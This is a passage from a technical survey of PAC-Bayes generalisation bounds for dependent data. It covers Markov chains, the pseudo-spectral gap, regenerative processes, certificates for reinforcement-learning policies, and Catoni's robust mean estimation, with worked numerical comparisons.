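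### Counting transitions

One could assume a lower limit on $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}$, say 0.1. Karagulyan and Alquier point out that the certificate is then wrong if the true value is 0.05 and needlessly wide if it is 0.9. They estimate it from the sample instead, with a method by Geoffrey Wolfer and Aryeh Kontorovich for chains with finitely many states:

1. Count how often each state follows each other state, with some smoothing, to get an estimate of $P$.
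2. Compute the reversed chain and the value $(1-\Lambda_k)/k$ from this estimate for $k=1,\dots,K$.
3. Take the largest value as $\hat\gamma$. Stopping at $K$ is safe because no later value can exceed $1/K$.

If $\hat\gamma$ is within a relative error $\varepsilon$ of $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, then the bound still holds with $(1+\varepsilon)/\hat\gamma$ in place of $1/\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}$ in the KL term, with probability at least $1-\delta-\alpha$.

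The available upper bound on $\alpha$ shrinks exponentially with $n$, but it can't be computed because its rate depends on two unknowns, $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}$ itself and $\pi_*$, the stationary probability of the rarest state. Karagulyan and Alquier therefore also assume $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}\ge n^{-a}$ for some chosen $a$ below 1, which is true for large enough $n$. They call their bound the first fully empirical PAC-Bayes bound for Markov chains. Its formula is computable, but its confidence level still depends on this assumption.

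For the two-state chain, the estimate is much more accurate than its guarantee implies. A sample of 10,000 steps contains about 80 crises, which is enough to estimate $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}$ with a typical error of 9%. If the unspecified constants in the limit on $\alpha$ are set to 1, guaranteeing an error below 50% with 95% confidence requires about 160,000 steps, and guaranteeing an error below 10% requires about five million.

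The estimate fails badly when the sample misses a state. If switches are a hundred times rarer, this happens in 29% of samples. With smoothing that adds one imaginary transition of each kind, such a sample gives $\hat\gamma\approx0.75$, while the true value is 0.001. The estimated effective sample size is then 7,500 instead of 10, and the rule that errs on every crisis step gets a certificate of about 11%, although its true risk is 24%. Only the assumption $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}\ge n^{-a}$, with any $a$ below 0.75, excludes this case.

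### Infinitely many states

A chain on infinitely many states has arbitrarily rare states, so $\pi_*=0$ and the limit on $\alpha$ becomes vacuous. This is a real obstacle, because a chain might contain a region that it almost never enters but takes a very long time to leave, and a sample that misses the region looks exactly like one from a fast chain. Karagulyan and Alquier credit Wolfer and Kontorovich with the argument that estimation is impossible here, even for countably many states, without strong restrictions on the chain.

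Their example of such a restriction is the autoregressive series

$$U_t=aU_{t-1}+\zeta_t,\qquad -1<a<1,$$

with independent standard normal noise $\zeta_t$. Its mixing time is infinite for the same reason that it is not $\varphi$-mixing: the effect of an extreme starting value can last arbitrarily long. The pseudo-spectral gap ignores such starting points because the stationary distribution gives them almost no weight. The series looks the same in both directions, and its one-step operator has the eigenvalues $1,a,a^2,\dots$, with the Hermite polynomials as eigenfunctions. The slowest function to fade is $U_t$ itself. Its correlation over a round trip of one step back and one forward is $a^2$, so

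$$\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}=1-a^2=\frac1{\mathrm{Var}(U_t)}.$$

One can therefore estimate it as the reciprocal of the average of $U_t^2$, capped at 1. For $a=0.5$ the true value is 0.75, and 10,000 observations have an effective size of 7,500. (For pairs of consecutive values, which a forecaster needs, $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}$ is half as large.)

The guarantee is again very loose. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the relative error of the estimate is at most

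$$\frac{24}{\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}^{3/2}}\sqrt{\frac{9+4\ln(1/\delta)}n}.$$

At $a=0.5$, $n=10{,}000$ and 95% confidence, the guaranteed error is 169%, although the actual error is below 4% in about 95% of samples. Reducing the guaranteed error to 10% takes 2.9 million observations. Karagulyan and Alquier also give a version without the unknown $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}$, for series with $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}\ge n^{-1/4}$. It multiplies the KL term by $1+24n^{-1/8}\sqrt{9+4\ln(1/\delta)}$, which at 95% confidence falls to 2 only when $n$ reaches about $2\times10^{16}$.

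The estimate also relies on knowing the noise variance. If the variance is 0.25 instead of 1, the estimator targets a value four times too large. Karagulyan and Alquier expect the same tools to handle an unknown noise variance and vector-valued series, but do not work out these cases.

### What the simulations show

Karagulyan and Alquier know the true $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}$ in their experiments, so they can compare the two versions of the bound. The chain has $d$ states, with $d$ equal to 4, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the predictors are the $d$ threshold rules that output 1 when the state is at least $\theta$. Sample sizes are 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. For each $d$ they take a very slow chain $P$ and an i.i.d. sequence $Q$ with the same stationary distribution, and simulate the mixtures $tP+(1-t)Q$ for $t=0,0.05,\dots,1$. Mixing in $Q$ multiplies every round-trip correlation by $t^{2k}$, so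 $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}$ is roughly $1-t^2$. At $t=0.95$ this is 0.0975, the same as for the chain that rarely switches.

Three regimes appear:

- **Small samples.** The computed bound is a poor approximation of the one with the true value, but both are vacuous. For 20 thresholds and $\delta=0.05$, the added term exceeds 1 whenever $n\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}$ is below about 48, which includes every chain at $n=10$.
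- **Larger samples and moderate dependence.** Both bounds are non-vacuous and nearly equal.
- **Very slow chains, with $t$ close to 1.** The computed bound becomes unreliable. (The paper attributes this to the "non-empirical" bound, probably by a slip, since that bound uses the true value.)

The last failure has the same cause as the missing crises. At $t=1$, the chain with 20 states spends 89% of its time in one state and leaves it with probability 0.001 per step, so about a third of 1,000-step trajectories stay in that state throughout.

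Each point in the plots comes from a single trajectory. In a separate check with 100 trajectories, at $n=1{,}000$ and $d=100$, the estimate of $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}$ was accurate for fast chains and less accurate for slow ones.

This is good evidence that the estimate works in ordinary cases, but the plotted values are not guaranteed to hold at the stated confidence level. The experiments use $\varepsilon=0.1/n^{1/3}$, about 0.0046 at $n=10{,}000$. At this $\varepsilon$, the limit on $\alpha$ is above 1, and the finite-predictor theorem behind the plots requires at least 14 million samples for 20 thresholds. The formula omits the term $10x/(n\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}})$, which at $n=10{,}000$ would add 0.006 to a value of 0.069 for independent data, and 0.06 to a value of 0.22 at $t=0.95$. The experiments also set $a=0.1$, which at this sample size assumes $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}\ge0.40$ and so excludes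 every mixture with $t\ge0.8$.

### Cutting the trajectory into independent cycles

*Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence* (Banerjee and Alquier, 2026) avoids estimating any coefficient by using regeneration times, when a process starts afresh, independently of its past. In the two-state chain, every visit to the calm state is a regeneration time, because the future then has the same distribution whatever the past was. Cutting the trajectory at these visits gives cycles that are independent of one another, though observations within a cycle may be dependent.

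Let $\Delta_j$ be the length of cycle $j$ and $L_j(\theta)$ the total loss of predictor $\theta$ over it. The long-run risk is the expected loss per cycle divided by the expected length, $R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[L_j(\theta)]/\mathbb{E}[\Delta_j]$. The deviation $\xi_j=\Delta_jR-L_j$ therefore has mean zero, and for a loss between 0 and 1 it is at most $\Delta_j$ in size. These deviations are independent across cycles, but they can be heavy-tailed, because a bounded loss can add up to a huge total over a long cycle. Banerjee and Alquier truncate them, as Alquier's thesis did for heavy-tailed losses. They set $\xi_j$ to zero in cycles longer than a fixed level $u$ and call the result $Y_j$.

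The proof then returns to the gambler of the martingale section. She stakes a fixed fraction $\eta<1/u$ of her fortune on each cycle, which multiplies the fortune by $1+\eta Y_j$. Truncation may tilt the game slightly in her favour, by at most

$$\beta(u)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_1\mathbf 1\{\Delta_1>u\}\big],$$

the part of the mean cycle length that comes from long cycles. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with $\beta$-mixing.) Dividing by $1+\eta\beta(u)$ after each cycle makes the fortune a supermartingale. She must stop after the first cycle that ends beyond time $n$, since one cannot tell that a cycle is the last complete one without knowing how long the next one is. The proof then removes the unfinished cycle at a cost of at most $u$.

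Let $D$ be the total length of the complete cycles, $M$ their number plus one, and $\hat r$ the average loss over them. With $q(x)=-\ln(1-x)-x$, which is about $x^2/2$ for small $x$, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[R]\le\mathbb{E}_\rho[\hat r]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac1\delta+\sum_{\Delta_j\le u}q(\eta\Delta_j)+\ln\frac1{1-\eta u}}{\eta D}+\frac1D\sum_{\Delta_j>u}\Delta_j+\frac{M\ln(1+\eta\beta(u))}{\eta D}.$$

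The sums run over complete cycles. The observed squared cycle lengths, which enter through $q$, replace both the variance term and the mixing coefficient. Everything except $\beta(u)$ is observable.

A typical sample of 10,000 steps from the two-state chain has 7,920 cycles of length 1 and 80 cycles that contain a crisis and average 26 steps. With $u=150$ and $\eta=0.0045$, the theorem adds 0.13 for one rule. The table compares this with the pseudo-spectral bound, using the true values of $\beta(u)$ and $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}$ and tuning parameters chosen for each column.

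| Bound on the long-run risk | Unknown quantity | Added for one rule | Added for a choice among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-spectral gap, as published | $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}$ | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Pseudo-spectral gap, variance at most 1/4 | $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}$ | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Regeneration at each calm step | $\beta(u)$ | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Banerjee and Alquier also give a two-sided version for a single predictor, with $\eta$ chosen from a short list after seeing the cycles. This version is looser and adds 0.44 here.

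If the cycles begin at crisis steps instead, the mean squared cycle length per step is 15 times as large, because one cycle then spans a whole calm spell. One has to choose the restart state before seeing the data.

### The tail term

At $u=150$, the unknown term contributes only 0.003 to the 0.13, so omitting it hardly changes the number, but the finite-sample guarantee is lost. The chain with rarer switches shows why the term is needed. In a sample without a crisis, every cycle has length 1. With the same $u$ and $\eta$, the observable part adds about 0.09, and the rule that errs on every crisis step gets a certificate of 14%. The unknown term is 0.25 in this case, and including it gives a valid certificate of 39%.

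In general, the importance of the tail term depends on how likely long cycles are. If $P(\Delta_1>t)$ falls exponentially and $u$ grows like $\ln n$, the tail term is of order $(\ln n)/n$, well below the leading $n^{-1/2}$. If the probability falls like $t^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>2$, the term is still of smaller order. For $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, it can be as large as the leading terms, which are of order $n^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$, so dropping it is unsafe.

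The situation is better for learning than for certification. Neither $\beta(u)$ nor the cycle lengths depend on the predictor, so for fixed $\eta$ the posterior that minimises the bound is the Gibbs distribution, with density proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_jL_j(\theta)\Big).$$

It contains no unknown constant, whereas in Karagulyan and Alquier's approach the estimate of $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}$ affects how far the posterior may move from the prior. Banerjee and Alquier choose $\eta$ by minimising the observable part of the bound over a grid, and prove an oracle inequality for the selected posterior. Suppose cycle lengths have exponential tails with unknown constants, and the prior gives weight of at least order $\epsilon^d$ to the predictors whose risk is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest. With $u=\lceil(\ln n)^2\rceil$, the expected risk of the selected posterior then exceeds the lowest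 risk by at most order $\sqrt{d\ln n/n}$, the same rate as for i.i.d. data. The procedure does not require knowing $d$ or the tail constants.

The constant in this rate is still larger for slow chains because it contains the root mean square of the cycle length. Making the switches a hundred times rarer multiplies this root mean square by about 9.5. Under a moment condition on the cycles, the best possible order for the error in estimating a single risk is $\sqrt{m/n}$, where $m$ is the mean cycle length.

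### Observing the regeneration times

The method requires knowing when the process restarts. For a chain with finitely or countably many observable states, every visit to a chosen state counts as a restart, whereas estimating the pseudo-spectral gap needs finitely many states. The method also covers some processes that are not Markov chains. If each customer in a queue takes two time slots to serve, the queue length alone is not a Markov chain, because it does not show whether the current customer is halfway done. But the queue restarts whenever it is empty. If a customer arrives in each slot with probability $p=0.3$, the mean time between restarts is 1.75 slots and its mean square is 8.3. At $p=0.45$, close to the server's capacity, these rise to 5.5 and about 500.

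A chain on the real line never returns to exactly the same point, so Esa Nummelin's splitting technique creates artificial restarts. It uses a region $S$ from which, with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the next state comes from one fixed distribution regardless of the position in $S$. At each visit to $S$, a coin toss with probability $\varepsilon$ of heads decides whether the chain restarts. For the autoregressive series with $a=0.5$ and $S=[-1,1]$, the next value has mean between −0.5 and 0.5, and the overlap of all these normal distributions gives $\varepsilon=0.62$. The series is in $S$ 61% of the time, so it restarts every 2.6 steps on average.

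Tossing the coin consistently with the steps the series actually took requires the transition density, and therefore $a$ and the noise distribution. Banerjee and Alquier acknowledge that the technique requires $S$ and $\varepsilon$, and cite an existing procedure for estimating a suitable region. They also mention a 2026 preprint by Karagulyan, Mikołaj Kasprzak and Alquier that estimates the pseudo-spectral gap for continuous chains. That approach also loses the finite-sample guarantee.

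### Certificates for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions, moves between states and collects rewards, and its experience forms a Markov chain under a fixed policy. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, certify the expected return of a policy, the sum of rewards in which a reward $k$ steps later counts for $\omega^k$, with a discount factor $\omega<1$. The data are $T$ independent episodes of $H$ steps each, with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average return under every posterior is at least its estimate minus

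$$R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{1-\omega^{2H}}{T(1-\omega^2)}\;\tau\;\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{\sqrt2}\delta\Big)}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a rescaled mixing time. The proof uses another of Paulin's inequalities, which applies to functions of a Markov chain that change little when one step changes.

According to Zitouni and colleagues, the 2011 bound of Fard and co-authors first bounds an intermediate error, and converting it to a bound on the return makes the required data grow like $(1-\omega)^{-4}$, which is $10^8$ at $\omega=0.99$. Bounding the return directly reduces this to $(1-\omega)^{-1}$, or 100.

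They built the bound into the training of Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, and tested it on four simulated MuJoCo robots. Training ran for a million steps with $\omega=0.99$. Every 20,000 steps, the method collected 100 fresh episodes of 500 steps, updated the posterior and computed a certificate at $\delta=0.1$. Performance remained competitive with the unmodified algorithm, and the certified returns rose as the policies improved. The certificates for the HalfCheetah robot became informative within 100,000 steps.

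Even with zero KL divergence and all 100 episodes, the formula subtracts $1.15\sqrt\tau\,R_{\max}$ from the estimate, which is $1.2R_{\max}$ for $\tau=1$, $11.5R_{\max}$ for $\tau=100$ and $36.5R_{\max}$ for $\tau=1{,}000$. The largest possible return is about $99R_{\max}$. Zitouni and colleagues tried fixed values of $\tau$ across this range and found that the certificates stayed meaningful even with large overestimates of $\tau$.

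For slow chains, a simpler approach is to treat each episode's return as a single bounded observation, since the episodes are independent. The same proof then gives a bound that subtracts $16.2R_{\max}$ regardless of the mixing time, which is tighter once $\tau$ exceeds about 196.

Zitouni and colleagues estimate $\tau$ from how quickly the autocorrelation of rewards and state features decays, and keep the largest value seen so far. They note that an overestimate only loosens the certificate, while an underestimate makes it overconfident. But the $\tau$ in the theorem is larger than the usual mixing time. For the chain that rarely switches, $\tau$ is 121 and the mixing time is 23. Autocorrelations also cannot detect a slow part of the environment that the episodes never reached.

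The importance weights cause a more serious problem. The fresh episodes come from one policy, and the method estimates the returns of other policies by applying importance weights to whole episodes. The proof assumes that changing step $h$ of an episode changes its return by at most $\omega^{h-1}R_{\max}$, but changing a single action can change the weight of the whole episode, and therefore its whole weighted return. The crudest correction would multiply the subtracted term by about 310. Treating each episode as one observation avoids the problem if clipping bounds the weighted returns.

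Computing a certificate every 20,000 steps also gives 50 certificates per run, each with a 10% chance of failure. A union bound that makes all 50 hold at once with 90% confidence would widen the term by a factor of about 1.6 when the KL divergence is zero, and by less when it is large.

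## How much tightness the weaker assumptions cost

The 100 spam filters can serve as a common test for the main bounds. The prior is uniform, the posterior puts all its mass on one filter, the loss is 0 or 1, and there are 10,000 messages. For each bound, suppose the analyst knows only what its theorem assumes, whether or not the messages are actually independent.

### One problem, six bounds

The KL divergence is $\ln100\approx4.61$, and $\ln(100/\delta)\approx7.60$ at $\delta=0.05$. As calculated earlier, the gap between true and observed error is at most 0.0195 under the classical bound and 0.224 under the chi-squared bound. The limits under the other four bounds are listed below.

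- **Efron–Stein:** for losses between 0 and 1, Kuzborskij and Szepesvári limit the variance proxy to $1/n$ and set $y=1/n$. Their published theorem then gives $2\sqrt{(4.61+1.35\ln(1/\delta))/n}=2\sqrt{8.64/10{,}000}=0.059$.
- **Supermartingale:** in the worst case, every observed and expected squared loss in Haddouche and Guedj's bound is 1. The best $\eta$ gives $2\sqrt{(4.61+\ln(2/\delta))/n}=2\sqrt{8.29/10{,}000}=0.058$.
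- **Dependency graph with $\chi^*=10$:** the effective size is 1,000, so $\mathrm{kl}(r\|R)\le(4.61+\ln(1{,}001/0.05))/1{,}000=0.0145$. Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)\ge2(p-q)^2$, turns this into a gap of $\sqrt{0.0145/2}=0.085$.
- **Markov chain with $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}=0.1$:** for a finite set of predictors, Karagulyan and Alquier prove a bound of $\sqrt{8(1+\varepsilon)\cdot7.60\cdot1.001/1{,}000}$. It holds only if $n$ exceeds about $3{,}800\,(1+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$, which at $n=10{,}000$ forces $\varepsilon$ up to 0.83. The gap is then 0.33.

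Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero in the last formula would give 0.247, but the theorem does not support that value at this sample size. Even $\varepsilon=0.1$ requires about 418,000 steps. Optimising $\lambda$ directly in their general theorem gives 0.323, a slight improvement.

The table repeats the calculation at $\delta=0.0001$. Its third column shows how many i.i.d. messages would give the same gap under the classical bound at $\delta=0.05$.

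| Bound | Gap at $\delta=0.05$ | Equivalent i.i.d. messages | Gap at $\delta=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.0195 | 10,000 | 0.026 |
| Alquier and Guedj, chi-squared | 0.224 | 76 | 5.0 |
| Kuzborskij and Szepesvári | 0.059 | 1,100 | 0.082 |
| Haddouche and Guedj, worst case | 0.058 | 1,150 | 0.076 |
| Ralaivola and colleagues, $\chi^*=10$ | 0.085 | 520 | 0.102 |
| Karagulyan and Alquier, $\gamma_{\mathrm{ps}}=0.1$ | 0.33 | 34 | 0.50 |

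At the higher confidence level, the chi-squared bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt{500}\approx22$ and becomes vacuous. The other bounds grow by 20% to 50%.

For a general posterior, the classical bound is slightly wider. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues quote McAllester's bound with an extra factor between $\sqrt n$ and $2+\sqrt{2n}$ inside the logarithm, which raises the gap to 0.025.

### How much of the extra width is avoidable

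The two KL bounds for heavy tails are about three times as wide as the classical one, mainly because the calculation treats the squared losses crudely. The variance of a 0–1 loss is at most 1/4. Using this value for both the observed and the expected squared deviations reduces Haddouche and Guedj's bound to 0.029. The sharper form of the Efron–Stein theorem, with a well-chosen $y$, gives 0.031.

The supermartingale of Chugg and colleagues gives a tighter bound still. It subtracts one sixth of the sum of the observed square and twice the expected square. When both squares are $\frac14$, this is $\frac16(\frac14+\frac24)=\frac18$, the constant in Hoeffding's lemma, so the gap for the upper bound on the risk is again 0.0195. For a bounded loss, replacing the range with a variance therefore need not loosen the bound.

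In the two dependent cases, part of the extra width reflects a real loss of information. An effective sample size of 1,000 instead of 10,000 widens the classical bound by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, to 0.062. The chromatic bound is wider than this only because of its $\ln(N+1)\approx6.9$ term and the use of Pinsker's inequality. For a filter with 12% observed errors, solving the $\mathrm{kl}$ inequality directly also gives a gap of 0.062.

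With 1,000 samples, the Markov bound is five times as wide as the classical bound because of its cruder variance term and the constants in Paulin's inequality.

The 0–1 loss also favours the classical bound, because its range is only twice its largest possible standard deviation. Now suppose a loss lies between 0 and $C$ and its square averages 1, both in the data and in expectation. The classical gap becomes $0.0195\,C$, while Haddouche and Guedj's stays at 0.058 whatever $C$ is, so theirs is smaller once $C$ exceeds about 3. The chi-squared bound gives 0.45 for a variance of 1, which is smaller than the classical gap once $C$ exceeds about 23. The classical bound gives no guarantee for an unbounded loss.

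### What finite variance alone cannot give

The $1/\sqrt\delta$ in the chi-squared bound is close to the best possible for the plain average of the losses when only the variance is known. *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (Catoni, 2010) compares the deviations of the average under the worst distribution with a given variance to those of other estimates of the mean.

Chebyshev's inequality is essentially exact for some distributions with bounded variance. Let a variable be 10,000 or −10,000 with probability $5\cdot10^{-9}$ each, and zero otherwise, so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. In 10,000 independent draws, a nonzero value appears with a probability of almost exactly 0.01%, and the average is then almost always 1 or −1. Chebyshev's inequality limits the deviation at 99.99% confidence to $\sqrt{1/(10{,}000\cdot0.0001)}=1$. For normally distributed data with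 the same variance, the deviation would stay within 0.039 at the same confidence.

The factor $\sqrt K$ for a choice among $K$ predictors is just as hard to avoid. For example, 100 predictors could have independent losses that equal $\pm2{,}208$ with a total probability of $5.1\times10^{-8}$ and are zero otherwise, which gives each a variance of 1/4. With 10,000 samples there are a million losses, so with 5% probability at least one is nonzero, and that predictor's average is then off by 0.22. The chi-squared bound on this error is 0.224. A two-sided guarantee that holds for every predictor, is stated in terms of the variance and uses the plain average can therefore hardly be tighter.

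Yet several of the KL bounds also rely on a second-moment assumption and depend only logarithmically on $1/\delta$. The lower bound does not apply to them because each fails to meet at least one of its conditions.

The one-sided bounds assume a non-negative loss. This assumption rules out cases like the last example, where the predictors look better than they are when a loss of −2,208 appears.

The bounds with an observed squared-loss term are two-sided, but their width depends on the sample. For example, we can apply the Efron–Stein bound of Kuzborskij and Szepesvári to the variable with values $\pm10{,}000$, treated as a single predictor, with $y=1/n$ and $\delta=0.0001$. In a typical sample every value is zero, and the sharper form of the bound gives 0.062. In the rare sample with one nonzero value, the average is off by 1, but the observed squares add up to $10^8$ and the bound rises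 to about 5.3. The bound widens in the samples where a narrow one would be false. This does not contradict Catoni's lower bound, which applies to guarantees of a fixed width.

Truncation changes the estimate itself. The ordinary average is the number $\theta$ that solves $\sum_i(Y_i-\theta)=0$. Catoni solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\psi\big(\alpha(Y_i-\theta)\big)=0,\qquad\psi(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(1+x+x^2/2),&x\ge0,\\-\ln(1-x+x^2/2),&x<0,\end{cases}$$

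where $\psi$, like the function in Holland's estimate, shrinks large values. Its exponential is at most $1+x+x^2/2$, so a finite variance is enough to bound the exponential moment. With a suitable $\alpha$, the estimate is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n-2\ln(2/\delta)}}$$

of the mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the example at $\delta=0.0001$, $\alpha$ is about 0.044, and the single value of 10,000 moves the estimate by about 0.026 instead of 1.

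| Guaranteed deviation for variance 1 and $n=10{,}000$ | 95% confidence | 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average, normal data | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| Average, worst distribution | 0.044 | 1.0 |
| Catoni's estimate, any distribution | 0.027 | 0.045 |

Catoni proves that the average is optimal for normal data, so no estimate can improve on the first row for every distribution with variance 1. The logarithm of $1/\delta$ is therefore unavoidable.

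The effect is smaller for less contrived distributions. Catoni simulated mixtures of two or three normal distributions with sample sizes from 100 to 2,000, and his estimates narrowed the confidence intervals by more than 25% in some cases.

The survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) notes that the estimate depends on the variance and the chosen confidence level. Catoni shows how to adapt to an unknown variance by comparing the intervals given by different guesses of its value. This roughly doubles the bound, which still contains the true variance and so cannot serve as a certificate. At $n=500$, the adapted estimate's deviations remain controlled up to a confidence of $1-10^{-9}$, while the worst-case deviations of the average grow rapidly above 99%.

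An interval that can be computed from the data requires a further assumption, such as a known bound on the kurtosis (the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance). With such a bound, Catoni estimates the variance and uses the estimate to set $\alpha$. Since $\alpha$ then depends on the data, he perturbs it at random and applies a PAC-Bayes inequality, with the distribution of the perturbed $\alpha$ as the posterior.

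PAC-Bayes bounds with truncated losses work on the same principle. One version from Alquier's thesis, restated by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, replaces the loss with $\ell-\frac{\lambda}{4n}\ell^2$, or with zero when $\ell > 4n/\lambda$. The new loss never exceeds $n/\lambda$, and its risk differs from the true risk by at most $\frac{\lambda}{4n}m_2$, a quarter of the correction in Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues' own version.

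### Copies of the same sample

Dependence limits how tight a bound can be, whatever the tails of the loss. If data come in runs of $k$ related samples, no bound that holds for all such data can guarantee an effective sample size above $n/k$. Otherwise, anyone with $n/k$ independent samples could copy each one $k$ times, apply the bound to the copies, and get a tighter guarantee than the best possible one for $n/k$ independent samples. With runs of ten copies, $\chi^*=10$, so the chromatic bound has the right effective size, $n/10$.

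Banerjee and Alquier turn this argument into a lower bound for regenerative processes. In their construction, every cycle has exactly $m$ steps, and one coin toss determines the label of all its observations. A sample of $n$ steps contains only $N=\lceil n/m\rceil$ tosses. The coin's probability of heads is either $\frac12-h$ or $\frac12+h$, with $h=1/(16\sqrt N)$. The KL divergence between the two possible distributions of the sample is at most $32Nh^2=\frac18$. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs by at most 1/4 between the two distributions.

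Any estimate of the probability can be used to guess which coin it is, by checking whether the estimate is below 1/2. Because the two distributions are so similar, every way of guessing is wrong at least 3/8 of the time for one of the coins. When the guess is wrong, the estimate is off by at least $h$, which is 0.002 for 10,000 steps in cycles of ten.

Their upper bound has the same order, $\sqrt{m/n}$. It assumes that the process starts at a regeneration time and that $\mathbb{E}[\Delta^{2+\varepsilon}]\le C\,m^{2+\varepsilon}$ for some $\varepsilon>0$, where $\Delta$ is the cycle length. The sample size must also be at least $48\,C\,m/\delta$.

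The upper and lower bounds match only up to a constant factor. At $\delta=0.05$ and $C=1$, the upper bound's constant is about 1,120 and the lower bound's is 0.044. For cycles of ten, the upper bound falls below 1 only after about 12.6 million steps.

The constant $C$ also includes some of the effect of dependence. In the chain that rarely switches, cycles that start at calm steps have a mean length of 1.25, so $n/m$ suggests an effective size of 8,000. But a few cycles contain a whole crisis, which makes the mean squared length 8.8 times the square of the mean. The effective size based on the variance of the average loss is only about 1,240. The ratio $n/m$ is therefore a good guide to the effective size only when cycles have similar lengths.

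### When dependence leaves the leading term

The copying argument covers the worst case, but most series are not made of copies. In *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the usual loss of sample size to the choice of inequality. When the data are split into independent blocks of $k$ samples, Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of a block's total loss, which is $k$, so it reduces the effective sample size by a factor of $k$ even if the samples within each block are independent. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance of the total, which is much smaller when the samples in a block are only weakly correlated.

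The same step works inside a PAC-Bayes proof. Let $v_k(\theta)$ be the variance of a block's total loss divided by $k$. For independent blocks, a loss between 0 and 1 and a fixed $\eta\le1/k$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[R]\le\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\eta n}+(e-2)\,\eta\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[v_k].$$

For the 100 filters with blocks of ten, Hoeffding's inequality gives a gap of 0.062. If the losses within a block are uncorrelated, $v_k$ is at most 1/4 and the new bound is 0.023, close to the i.i.d. value. If each block holds ten copies of one example, $v_k$ can be 2.5, and the new bound is 0.074. Using the smaller bound requires knowing that $v_k$ is small.

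Ziemann and colleagues extend this idea to learning with the squared loss. Their learner picks the predictor with the lowest average squared error. They show that its mean squared distance from the best predictor in the class is at most of order

$$V\,\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

for a class with $d$ parameters. The mixing time appears only in smaller terms, which matter until the sample is large enough. The result has several conditions:

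- The series is stationary and $\beta$-mixing, with blocks long enough that the remaining dependence between them is negligible.
- The class of predictors is convex or contains the true conditional mean of the target given the input.
- The class is "weakly sub-Gaussian", which roughly means that two predictors that are close on average cannot be far apart on rare inputs. Finite classes, bounded smooth functions and linear regression with light-tailed features all qualify.

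The factor $V$, called the weak variance, is the variance of a normalised sum over time, in which each term is the best predictor's error multiplied by a function of the input. Dependence in the data can still affect $V$ through this sum.

The chain that rarely switches shows the difference. Suppose crisis is coded as 1 and calm as 0, and the learner forecasts the next state from the present one. The best forecast is the true probability of crisis given the present state, so its errors are martingale differences and are uncorrelated over time. Their variance is 0.0156, and no extra factor is needed for the chain's long memory. If the learner can only forecast a constant, the best choice is 0.2, and the errors persist as long as the state does. The variance of one error is then 0.16, but the weak variance is 6.24, which is 39 times as large. After 10,000 steps, the standard error of the estimated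 constant is 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for independent data.

The earlier *Learning with little mixing* (Ziemann and Tu, 2022) covers only the first kind of problem, in which the best predictor equals the conditional mean of the target given past inputs. It also requires a condition called trajectory hypercontractivity, with an exponent $\alpha$ above 1, to keep the mixing time out of the smaller terms. Every bounded class satisfies the condition with $\alpha=1$, but that exponent is too small.

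The sample size needed for these guarantees can be very large. For linear regression with bounded features and martingale noise, Ziemann and colleagues require $n$ to exceed a multiple of $k^2$, where $k$ is the block length. The multiple grows with the ratio of the largest squared error to the error variance. In the forecasting example, with one feature per state, $\delta=0.05$ and their unspecified constant set to 1, the condition requires about 500 million steps. Counting transitions over 10,000 steps estimates both switching probabilities with standard errors below half a percentage point, so the condition is probably far stricter than necessary.

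These results concern the distance between the learned predictor and the best one, not the risk that a PAC-Bayes certificate bounds. The certificate's error depends on how the losses correlate over time, and losses can be correlated even when the forecast errors are not. A larger or better class of predictors would not change how a given predictor's losses correlate.
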